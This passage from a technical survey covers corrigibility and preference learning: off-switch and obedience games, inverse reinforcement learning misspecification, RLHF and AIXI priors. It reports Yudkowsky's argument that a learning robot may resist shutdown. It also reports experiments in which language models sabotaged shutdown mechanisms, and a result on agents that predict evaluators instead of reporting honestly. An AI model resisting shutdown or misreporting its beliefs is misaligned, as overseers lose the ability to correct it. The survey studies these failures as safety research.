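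Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume the human picks moves partly to inform it. The robot can then infer that someone who wanted the mixed structure would put a block on top, which leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the other goal. With a perfectly rational human, this corrects any prior strictly between 0 and 1. However, it relies on a different assumption about how goals lead to behaviour, which can also be wrong. A person who wanted the mixed structure but started at the side would now get the wrong one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this kind of sensitivity, and reply that people have more control over the outcome when the robot responds more strongly to their actions.

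### When a robot should just obey

If a robot's model of the human may be wrong, the robot might do better to follow orders without interpreting them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares following orders with interpreting them in a repeated game. In each round the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to take it. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features. The robot sees the features but has to infer the weights from the orders.

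Under the obedience theorem, the optimal robot follows every order if and only if the human is rational. A rational human's orders rule out all weights under which any of those orders was not the best choice, so the latest order is best under every remaining set of weights and therefore under their average. If the human makes mistakes, the optimal robot does at least as well in expectation as a blindly obedient one in every round, and in the long run it follows only optimal orders. The proof of the long-run result assumes realizability.

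In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues gave the robot the wrong list of features. A robot with surplus features was more obedient than one with the correct list, and still eventually outperformed blind obedience. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than blind obedience. This makes sense because surplus features leave the true weights in the robot's hypothesis class, with zeros for the irrelevant features, whereas missing features exclude them. A robot with missing features therefore can't explain some good orders and attributes them to human error. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

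The same paper makes a case for ignoring the prior. These simulated robots used the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the human's orders most probable. If any robot that acts on an estimate of the weights would follow the human's first order, a maximum likelihood robot will too. A robot that uses the posterior average may refuse a sensible first order if its prior is bad enough. The maximum likelihood robot also takes the same actions if it misjudges how error-prone the human is, because the mistake rescales all the estimated weights and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The same mistake can change what a Bayesian robot does, because the assumed error rate determines how far orders can outweigh the prior.

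This doesn't contradict the signalling-game simulations, in which robots that kept only a single best estimate never deferred. Those robots were deciding whether to ask a human at all, whereas the robot here already has an order and is deciding whether to follow it.

Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features based on policy mixing, which combines inference with plain obedience. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and records how often its own estimate, fitted to one order at a time, would have led it to the ordered action. A maximum likelihood robot with an adequate list of features should nearly always agree with the orders. A robot that agrees less often keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the others' results in the long run.

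Carey objects that the check relies on the part of the system that may be broken. Suppose the robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the human choose the good one every time, predicts this perfectly and passes the check. It then performs the bad one indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never obey a shutdown command.

### Fully updated deference

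Carey's examples all involve a mistake by the programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that learning can make a robot stop deferring to humans even when it reasons as its designers intended.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a robot that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to shut it down. The robot rules out blue and considers the other two theories. Suppose it expects that people would achieve 60% of the best possible outcome without it, whichever theory is right. Guessing would achieve 50% on average, so shutdown looks better than guessing. But the robot could also resist shutdown, find out which theory is right and act on it. It expects this to achieve 100%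 minus whatever is lost in finding out, so it accepts shutdown only if finding out would lose more than 40%.

In general, the robot compares three quantities:

- acting now: max E[U(a)], the best average over its theories
- shutting down: E[U(h)], where h is what people would do without it
- learning first: E[max U(a)] − c, where c is the cost of learning

If the robot is at least as capable as people, max U(a) is at least U(h) under every theory. Learning first then beats shutting down whenever c is smaller than the robot's average advantage, which grows with its capabilities. The robot can work this out in advance, so it may resist shutdown long before it has finished learning. If one of its theories is true, this may do people little harm. In the example, all three are false, so more evidence only helps the robot choose among false theories.

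Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", replied in the same 2022 exchange that this could happen only if the designers gave every other theory zero probability. He added that a prior could exclude the exact truth and still do well if it included a close substitute that gave people 99.9% of the achievable value. He also pointed out that "keep observing" is an action the robot can propose. If the robot isn't certain that people would allow this, it has a reason to ask, and if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, people have little to object to.

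A robot with a sound prior would also have good reason to keep learning for a long time. If it expects to act for a billion years, a delay of a thousand years takes up only a millionth of that time, which is worth accepting for even a slight chance of avoiding a serious mistake about what people want.

Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people can currently write down will settle far from what people value once gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile. He also argued that a perfect rule would remove the need to stop the machine without ensuring that people could stop it. If the designers had left out one line of the rule, the finished machine would not let them add it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* identifies the crux as whether the robot could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of human values.

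Russell is right that the paperclip example depends on an extreme prior. But his reply deals mainly with priors that exclude the truth, and a robot can also become certain of something false by misreading the evidence. The 99.9% substitute is also less reassuring than it sounds, because when the truth is missing, the posterior settles on the theory that best predicts what people do, which may not be the one closest to what they value. Some differences in values may never show in behaviour. Uncertainty about goals can protect people from errors that the prior and the model of behaviour allow for, but to protect them from other errors, the robot needs a reason to obey that does not come from its beliefs about goals.

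### Ranking obedience above the task

For Carey's small, verified shutdown module to be reliable, the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or bypass it, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions are all wrong. Carey thought such a design was feasible but did not provide one.

Nayebi's ranked objectives are an attempt to provide these incentives. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task. The task payoff has to lie between −B and B, and the weights α₁ to α₅ have to satisfy, among other conditions,

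α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

The deference term is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts or switches itself off. Failing to wait therefore reduces the agent's total by 2α₁, and the condition ensures that this loss is larger than any gain from the other terms combined.

Carey's faulty robot, for example, believes that the risky action is worth 54. With B set to 54, the five weights 220, 111, 110, 109 and 1 meet the conditions if every irreversible action incurs the full low-impact penalty. The agent then loses 440 if it acts without approval. It could gain at most 220 from truthfulness, 109 from low impact and 108 from the task, a total of 437, so it waits whatever it believes about θ.

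The guarantee no longer depends on a prior over goals, but it still depends on the agent's beliefs about the world. The agent scores its effect on the off switch by comparing what it expects to happen with what it would expect if it did nothing. If it wrongly believes that an action leaves the switch working, it receives no penalty. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average. The proof of net benefit assumes a vigilant human, who switches the agent off whenever its action has a lower expected value than shutdown.

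In practice, an agent would have to learn at least some of the five terms. Nayebi shows that the probability of failure in a single round is at most a constant times the errors in learning and planning. With the weights above and perfect planning, keeping this bound at 1% requires the learned total to be within 0.0015 of the true total. Designers can choose weights with wider gaps, but this also magnifies errors in the higher-ranked terms. The theorem uses the largest error across all possible situations, which tests on ordinary cases cannot establish. Nayebi accepts that the remaining risk lies in the coverage of the data and the quality of evaluation.

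The theorem for repeated rounds is much more restrictive. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by B, where γ is the discount factor, the value the agent places on each round relative to the one before. The low-impact margin is always smaller than α₄, and the four safety weights add up to more than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The bound on failure also contains a factor that grows like (1/γ)ᵀ over T rounds. For such small γ, this factor exceeds 400 million after ten rounds, so the theorem guarantees little for an agent that plans far ahead.

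Benavoli and colleagues argue for ranking on other grounds. If obeying a shutdown instruction is one more term in a sum, a large enough task payoff can outweigh it. Nayebi prevents this by capping the task payoff. Benavoli and colleagues instead use lexicographic utilities, in which no amount of task value can make up for evading shutdown, so they need no cap. They also cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The system prompt is meant to take precedence over the user's message, but most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Formal priority evidently did not make these models rank the instruction above the task.

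## Learning preferences when behaviour cannot settle them

The assistance games all assumed some link between what people want and what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses such a link to infer a person's reward function from a record of their behaviour. In its Bayesian form, the posterior probability of a reward function R is proportional to

P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior over goals. P(behaviour | R) comes from a behavioural model, an assumption about how someone who wanted R would act. The most common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

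P(a | s) ∝ e^(βQ(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and β is the rationality parameter. A person with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost always chooses the best action. (This β is the reciprocal of the one in the off-switch game, where a larger value meant a less reliable human.) *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers often leave β at 1 or pick another fixed value by rule of thumb.

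It is hard to make a prior over goals neutral. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that a uniform prior over reward functions can still favour some policies over others. Suppose a person can turn left to reach one destination or right to choose between two, and the prior treats all three destinations alike. The best destination is on the right with probability 2/3, so the prior favours turning right by 2 to 1 before any behaviour is observed. A prior learned from earlier tasks may do better, but it still needs a behavioural model to connect goals with choices.

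### Reward functions and planners

The behavioural model may be unknown too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns R into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy p(R).

In one poker example, Alice calls a bet. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want to win money and be judging his hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging his hand by his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call.

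Their Theorem 1 generalises this by showing that, for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This holds because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy. Observing behaviour therefore cannot distinguish between planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy, so their relative odds stay the same as in the prior.

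Some ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward function or doubling it doesn't change which actions are best. Observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments removes most of the remaining ambiguity. But ambiguity about which combination of planner and reward produced the behaviour can remain even after observation in every environment. A machine can't hedge against this ambiguity either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever policy the machine follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

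### Why a simplicity prior does not help

The usual cure for this kind of problem is to favour simple hypotheses, as the universal prior does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd accounts of a person are almost as simple as any account can be:

- The person is fully rational, and their only goal is to do exactly what they do.
- The person is fully anti-rational. They hate doing exactly what they do, and always choose what they hate most.
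- The person has no preferences and simply follows the policy.

Applying the planner to the reward function in the shortest pair that fits the behaviour gives the policy, and a short program can turn that policy into any of the three absurd pairs. Each absurd pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. As with the universal prior, c is small in any reasonable programming language but huge in some perverse ones. The same argument applies to a pair with both signs flipped, in which the person wants the opposite of R and plans in the opposite way. If c is 10, the flipped pair has at least about a thousandth of the true pair's weight however much data arrives, and it may even have more weight than the true pair.

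Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't fix this. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but it would allow hybrids, such as one in which a person has no preferences in half of all situations and is fully rational in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the shortest one. It has to cover how strong each bias is, including why anchoring (letting an irrelevant number affect what one will pay) seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim is a conjecture, and the argument for it is weak. A sensible account may be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, particularly if human brains work by planning towards goals. The argument might also rule out simplicity as a guide to physics, since we could equally describe the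 universe by "laws" that just list every event, yet few people draw that conclusion.

This objection does not rule out the sign-flipped pair, which is about as long as the sensible account whether or not that account is the shortest. The comparison with physics also fails, because two theories that predict the same events are equally useful to a forecaster, but a robot that pursues R does the opposite of one that pursues −R.

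This ambiguity also removes the protection that the off-switch game offers. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to be a rational person for whom its action is worth +1 or an anti-rational person for whom it is worth −1. Either owner would let the action go ahead, so the robot learns nothing from the owner's decision and its incentive to defer is zero.

### How much designers have to assume

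Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what is rational or worth wanting that it could not have learned from observation alone. People evidently share many of these. For example, *normative assumptions regret* notes that almost everyone considers anchoring a bias rather than a value. The post proposes using people's expressions of regret as one source of such assumptions.

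One reply to the impossibility result is that the assumptions can be simple. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong imagines a short program that searches an agent's source code for a component that scores histories and another that uses those scores to pick actions. If it finds both and can verify that they control the agent, it returns the scoring component as the reward function. The program can be far shorter than the reward function it finds. But it would find nothing in a human brain, which has no such labelled parts, and Armstrong accepts that a version for humans would have to be more complicated.

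We can rule out the worst error, the sign-flipped account, with the weak assumption that people get more of what they want than random behaviour would give them. This assumption doesn't rule out the account in which a person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, which treats every bias as a goal. Separating biases from goals takes many more assumptions, and we can't test them by observing behaviour.

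Other kinds of data can test some assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the behavioural model from tasks where the reward is known, then applies it to tasks where the reward is unknown. This works if people make the same kinds of mistake in both. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers users with confirmation bias, who learn more from feedback that supports their expectations. Such a user can behave exactly like an unbiased user in an environment where the rewards have a different scale. It therefore proposes deliberately altering the feedback and observing how the user responds.

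Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that even assuming people have a utility function is a normative commitment, and that this assumption moves the gap between facts and values without closing it. That seems right, but moving the gap can still be useful if most people would accept the new assumption after examining it.

A similar result applies to the beliefs of AI systems. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. An agent that reports its beliefs and one that predicts the evaluator's verdict give the same answers throughout training, but their answers can differ later on questions the evaluator would get wrong.

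### A wrong rationality parameter

In practice, designers choose a behavioural model and hope it is close enough. An example with two candidate reward functions shows how badly this can go. A robot watches a person repeatedly choose between a careful and a quick way of doing a job. The careful way is worth 4 more than the quick way under the true reward function, but 0.5 less under the rival. The person is tired and distracted, with β = 0.25, and so picks the careful way 73 times out of 100. The robot initially gives the two reward functions equal probability.

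| β the robot assumes | Careful choices predicted by the true goal | Careful choices predicted by the rival | Odds after 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 49% | 4,400 to 1 for the true goal |
| 0.25 (correct) | 73% | 47% | 1.3 million to 1 for the true goal |
| 1 | 98% | 38% | 180 billion to 1 for the rival |

With β = 1, the robot becomes almost certain that the person prefers the quick way, even though they chose the careful way nearly three-quarters of the time. Someone who had the true goal and was as rational as the robot assumes would hardly ever choose the quick way, so each quick choice multiplies the odds in favour of the rival goal by about 35. Each careful choice multiplies the odds in favour of the true goal by only 2.6. Neither goal predicts the observed 73% of careful choices, so the posterior favours the goal whose predictions are closer in relative entropy to the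 person's behaviour. This would have happened even with prior odds of a billion to one in favour of the true goal.

The posterior favours the wrong reward function for any assumed β above about 0.66. Below that it favours the true one, though with less confidence if β is very low. Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry in general terms by showing that, after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise designers who can't measure β to err on the low side.

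One way to measure β, the rationality parameter in the Boltzmann model, is to fit it to feedback from a person whose reward function is known. This was tested in simulated grid worlds, using five pieces of feedback from a simulated human for each of four reward functions. When the feedback was very noisy, inference with the fitted β was much better than with β = 1 and nearly as good as with the true value. Fitting β also helped when the human had systematic biases that the Boltzmann model doesn't describe.

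### Which modelling errors IRL tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in the behavioural model are harmless when data is unlimited. They compared the Boltzmann model with the optimality model, which assumes that people always take a best action, and the maximal causal entropy model, which assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. A learned reward function can meet either of two standards: having the same best policies as the true one, or ranking all policies in the same order.

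| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |
| Optimality | None | None |

A wrong β is harmless here but disastrous in the example because the two cases allow different hypotheses. Like the maximum likelihood robot of Milli and colleagues, an algorithm that assumes too large a β can compensate by learning a smaller reward. The robot in the example couldn't, because its class didn't include a goal under which the careful way was worth 1 more. That goal would have predicted the 73% exactly, so the robot would have settled on it and correctly favoured the careful way.

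None of the three models is robust to an error in the person's discount factor or in the transition function (how actions lead to new states). The 2022 paper assumed that a small error of this kind would at least produce a similar ranking. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this is not guaranteed.

They measure the gap between reward functions by the STARC distance, which runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are reversed. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two standardised reward functions. A model f is ε-robust to a model g if an algorithm that assumes f always learns a reward function within ε of the truth when the person actually follows g. (The definition also requires that f and g differ, that the algorithm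 is equally accurate when f is correct, and that g never produces a policy f rules out.) Potential shaping with discount factor γ means adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Their Theorem 4 is then:

*Suppose potential shaping with γ never changes the output of the behavioural model f_γ. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, then f_γ₁ fails to be ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ₂ for every ε < 0.5. This holds for the STARC distance defined by any discount factor γ₃ and any transition function under which actions sometimes matter.*

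All three standard models satisfy the condition, and γ₁ and γ₂ can be as close as we like. The reason is that shaping with a discount factor of 0.99 can add a loan to the reward function, which gives 99 now and takes back 100 one step later. A person whose discount factor is 0.99 is indifferent to a loan like this of any size, and would behave the same if it were reversed. At a discount factor of 0.98, the loan is worth 99 − 98 = 1, so a large enough version outweighs everything else. Judged at 0.98, a reward function with a huge loan is therefore almost the opposite of one with the same loan reversed. Since both lead to the same behaviour, no single learned reward function can be close to both. If we judge at 0.99 instead, the problem moves to the algorithm, which can add loans that break even at 0.98 without changing how well it fits the data.

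Theorem 5 gives the same result for the transition function. Theorem 3 implies that for any continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, nearly opposite reward functions can produce almost identical policies. For example, someone who slightly likes an outcome and someone who slightly dislikes it both behave almost at random.

These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and few people's values contain enormous loans that cancel out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the class of reward functions could avoid some of the negative results. Their 2022 paper sketches how a prior might do this. If a set of likely reward functions contains the true one with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm chooses from that set whenever it can, and the model is robust within it, then the chosen reward function is good enough with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee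 therefore depends on whether the set that the prior marks as likely contains the true reward function.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but this result requires a human whose behaviour deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the average relative entropy between the real and assumed behaviour, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The condition roughly means that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Small model errors also led to small reward errors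 in their experiments, including some with human players of the game Lunar Lander.

How reassuring this is depends on c. If a person chooses between two options according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and the options' rewards can differ by up to 5, then c is at most 0.0066 and the bound is about 300 times the model error. Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes that a single reward function fits best, which is rarely true of real data. They also object that two reward functions with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders.

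A good fit to behaviour doesn't guarantee that the model is right. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model with a wrong assumption, such as the wrong discount factor, can fit behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards, although some predictions about new situations remain correct. Sometimes a poor fit does reveal that the model is wrong. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention whose behaviour standard IRL could not reproduce, even with an extra reward term and adjustable noise.

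The type of error matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a robot inferred biased people's preferences far less accurately when it wrongly assumed they were Boltzmann-rational than when it knew their biases. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away, and the robot concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

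### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models mostly learn preferences from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses, developers fit a reward function to their choices, and the model then trains to score well on it. The usual fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model with two options:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1/(1 + e^(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

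The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways people violate this model. One is that they disagree with each other, and pairwise choices can't reveal how. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison splits 50–50, as it would in a second population where all six rankings were equally common. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of people in the second. The survey reports that identifying the mix of preferences requires rankings of three or more responses.

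People's preferences can also form a cycle. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses, a to d, in which people prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. No reward function fits these preferences. The log odds of people's choices, weighted by how often the model produces each response, favour {a, b} over {c, d}, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives {a, b} the lower average.

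Most methods also assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead studies people who are still learning how to get what they want. It proves guarantees for some cases and impossibility results for others.

A richer behavioural model can make the ambiguity worse. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response an average reward r and a noise level s, which represents how much opinions of it vary. Doubling every r and every s leaves all the comparison probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine either scale. The paper adds two yes-or-no questions about each response, whether its value exceeds a lower threshold τ₁ and whether it exceeds a higher threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard bell curve that match the two shares of yes answers, then s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁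 − z₂) and r = τ₁ + sz₁. This recovers both numbers if everyone understands the thresholds in the same way and opinions follow a bell curve.

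## AIXI: how a bad universal prior can fix behaviour permanently

In assistance games and inverse reinforcement learning, the prior is mostly over what people want. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, doesn't need to infer a goal, because it receives a numerical reward at every step. Its prior is over environments, which are theories of how the world responds to actions. It gives some weight to every computable environment, so it never rules out the true environment if that environment is computable. Yet a change of prior that would add only a few bits to a predictor's total loss can lock AIXI into almost any behaviour permanently.

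### What AIXI maximises

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy π picks an action for every possible history. Its value in an environment ν, written V(π, ν), is the expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI combines all the environments in a Bayes mixture ξ, using a universal prior w, and follows the policy with the highest value in that mixture. At the start, this value is

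V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average under the prior, although another agent may earn more in a particular environment. The average depends on the weights the prior assigns to environments, and those weights depend on the choice of universal machine.

For prediction, that choice matters less as data arrives. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) analyses a predictor trained on one machine's prior and tested on another's. If description lengths on the two machines differ by at most c bits, the two priors' weights for any hypothesis differ by a factor of at most 4ᶜ. The guarantee on average performance keeps the same form, and its constants do not grow with the number of predictions. They can be large, though, since 4ᶜ is about a million when c is 10.

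These results assume that the data does not depend on what the predictor believes, whereas AIXI's actions determine what it sees. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that AIXI learns to predict the value of the policy it follows, but generally not the value of actions it never takes. Two priors can therefore give the same predictions for everything the agent will experience but different predictions for what would happen if it acted differently. If it never does, its experience cannot show which predictions are right. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, and construct two priors to prove it.

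### A prior that makes every action equally good

The indifference prior (their Theorem 6) applies to an agent with a finite lifetime, which cares only about the first m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Take an ordinary universal machine U and build another, U′, that treats the first m bits of any program as a key. At step k, U′ swaps the agent's action for the other one if bit k of the key is 1. It then runs the rest of the program on U.

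Each environment now comes in 2ᵐ equally weighted versions, one for each key, that differ only in how they scramble the actions. Whatever the agent does, the action that reaches the environment is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning doesn't help, because each step uses a new bit of the key. Every policy therefore has the same value, and what AIXI does depends only on how it breaks ties.

The machine in this construction has to be chosen for a particular lifetime of m steps, and the theorem no longer holds if the agent lives longer. Leike and Hutter note a similar weakness in prediction. The number of errors a universal predictor makes on a computable sequence is bounded by the length of the shortest program for it, so if every such program is longer than m bits, the bound guarantees nothing about the first m predictions. But a predictor with a poor start will recover, whereas the second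 prior that Leike and Hutter construct can prevent an agent from ever recovering.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's Theorem 7 proves that for any computable policy π, any universal prior ξ and any ε above zero, there is another universal prior under which π's next action is the only optimal one, provided that the agent has followed π so far and π's expected future reward under ξ is still above ε. They call this a dogmatic prior, because the threat of punishment makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

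Here is the proof with ε = 0.05. First, define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν pays 0 forever, an outcome that Leike and Hutter call hell. Because π is computable, ν belongs to the class of environments that AIXI considers. Now mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (0.05/2)ξ

Only the ratio of the weights matters. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 1/1.05 ≈ 0.952 for ν and 0.05/1.05 ≈ 0.048 for ξ. Every environment keeps some of the weight it had in ξ, so the new prior is still universal.

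While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept (an observation with its reward) the same probability. The likelihood ratio is 1 at each step, and the posterior weights stay at 0.952 and 0.048 however long the agent lives. Its options are then worth:

- following π: V(π, ξ), which is more than 0.05
- deviating: 0.952 × 0 + 0.048 × (at most 1), which is at most 0.048

So the agent follows π, and by following it, avoids the only evidence that could show ν to be false.

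The new prior gives every environment at least a fortieth of its old weight. By the log-loss bound for Bayes mixtures, a predictor that switched from ξ to ξ′ would lose at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, over all its predictions. An agent's loss may never end, because it may never take the action that would correct its beliefs, as in the example of the machine with two levers. Theorem 7 shows that a prior can lock an agent into any computable policy in the same way.

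Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, reworks the proof by giving every environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π and turns into hell if it deviates. With ε = 0.05, the prior moves 95% of each environment's weight to its twin. The agent can learn whatever following π reveals, but that evidence never changes the odds between an environment and its twin. Checking the agent's forecasts would not expose the dogma, because its forecasts of what it will actually see can all be correct.

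Leike and Hutter illustrate the effect with an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. Suppose the policy π gets only every third bit right. An agent held to π averages 1/3 per bit, less than the 1/2 it would average by guessing at random. It may foresee that its next answer will be wrong and give it anyway. An agent that considers only the next reward can deviate from π, because when it expects π's answer to earn nothing, giving the other answer can't lower that reward.

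More generally, the agent may stop following π once it expects π to earn 0.05 or less. With a finite lifetime, a suitable prior can rule this out. There are only finitely many possible histories, and π's expected reward under ξ is always positive, so the threshold ε can be set below the smallest of these expected rewards. For an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is therefore the only optimal one under some universal prior (Corollary 9). The result for an infinite lifetime is slightly weaker. For any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI earn almost exactly what that policy would earn, in every environment (Corollary 8).

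Leike also constructs a prior that disables AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that acts only on programs whose claims about expected reward it can prove. The universal machine that defines this prior works like the original machine, except that it also searches for a contradiction in standard arithmetic and would output an impossible reward estimate if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the two machines always give the same outputs. But arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't verify any program and has nothing to act on. A system that depends on proofs can therefore fail because of how its designers wrote down the prior, even if the probabilities are unchanged.

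### What remains of AIXI's optimality

These results also affect the well-known definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which measures an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI maximises this quantity, V(π, ξ), so it gets the top score by definition if the test and the agent use the same prior.

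If AIXI and the intelligence test use different priors, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. This happens when AIXI has a dogmatic prior that holds it to a policy that does badly on the test. The test's prior can also be chosen so that a given AIXI does badly. If 99% of the weight is on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, AIXI scores at most 1%, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 99%. Leike and Hutter also show that an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. *From AGI to ASI* presents AIXI as the upper bound of this intelligence measure. That is correct when AIXI and the measure use the same universal Turing machine, but every other agent's score depends on which machine is chosen.

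Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy π is Pareto optimal. If a rival policy does better than π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it does not dominate π. Leike concludes that AIXI is a "relative" theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of prior.

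### Are these priors too unnatural to matter?

The objection that nobody would choose such a machine has some force. On an ordinary machine, an environment that punishes deviations from π has a counterpart of about the same length that rewards them, so their effects should roughly cancel. A dogmatic prior has to favour the punishing environment heavily. Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural and hope that the results will guide the search for natural ones.

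This intuition is hard to turn into a rule, though. One candidate rule allows only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with short interpreters. The dogmatic machine with ε = 0.05 needs only five extra bits to imitate the standard one. The interpreter for the other direction has to include a description of π, but that is also short if π is "do nothing". A limit on interpreter length would therefore have to be very strict to exclude such a prior, and we would still have to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter also discuss Markus Müller's attempt to weight machines by how easily others imitate them, which failed because no stable set of weights exists.

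Averaging over all machines does not help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* places a prior over the machines themselves and proves that this yields the same class of priors as before. Anyone who wants to favour natural machines still has to decide how much weight each machine gets.

Even choosing a natural universal Turing machine would not make AIXI learn to act well in every environment. Leike presents a theorem of Laurent Orseau's that applies to every universal prior. Suppose one action always gives a reward of ½, and exploring the other means a long stretch with no reward. At some point a Bayesian agent decides that exploring is no longer worth the lost reward, and stops. Another computable environment is identical up to that point, but exploring afterwards would lead to a reward of 1 forever. In that environment, the agent never finds this out and falls short of the best achievable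 value by ½ from then on. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Missing a gain is less alarming than being held to harmful behaviour by a dogmatic prior, but in both cases the prior fixes the agent's behaviour permanently.

### Exploration and its dangers

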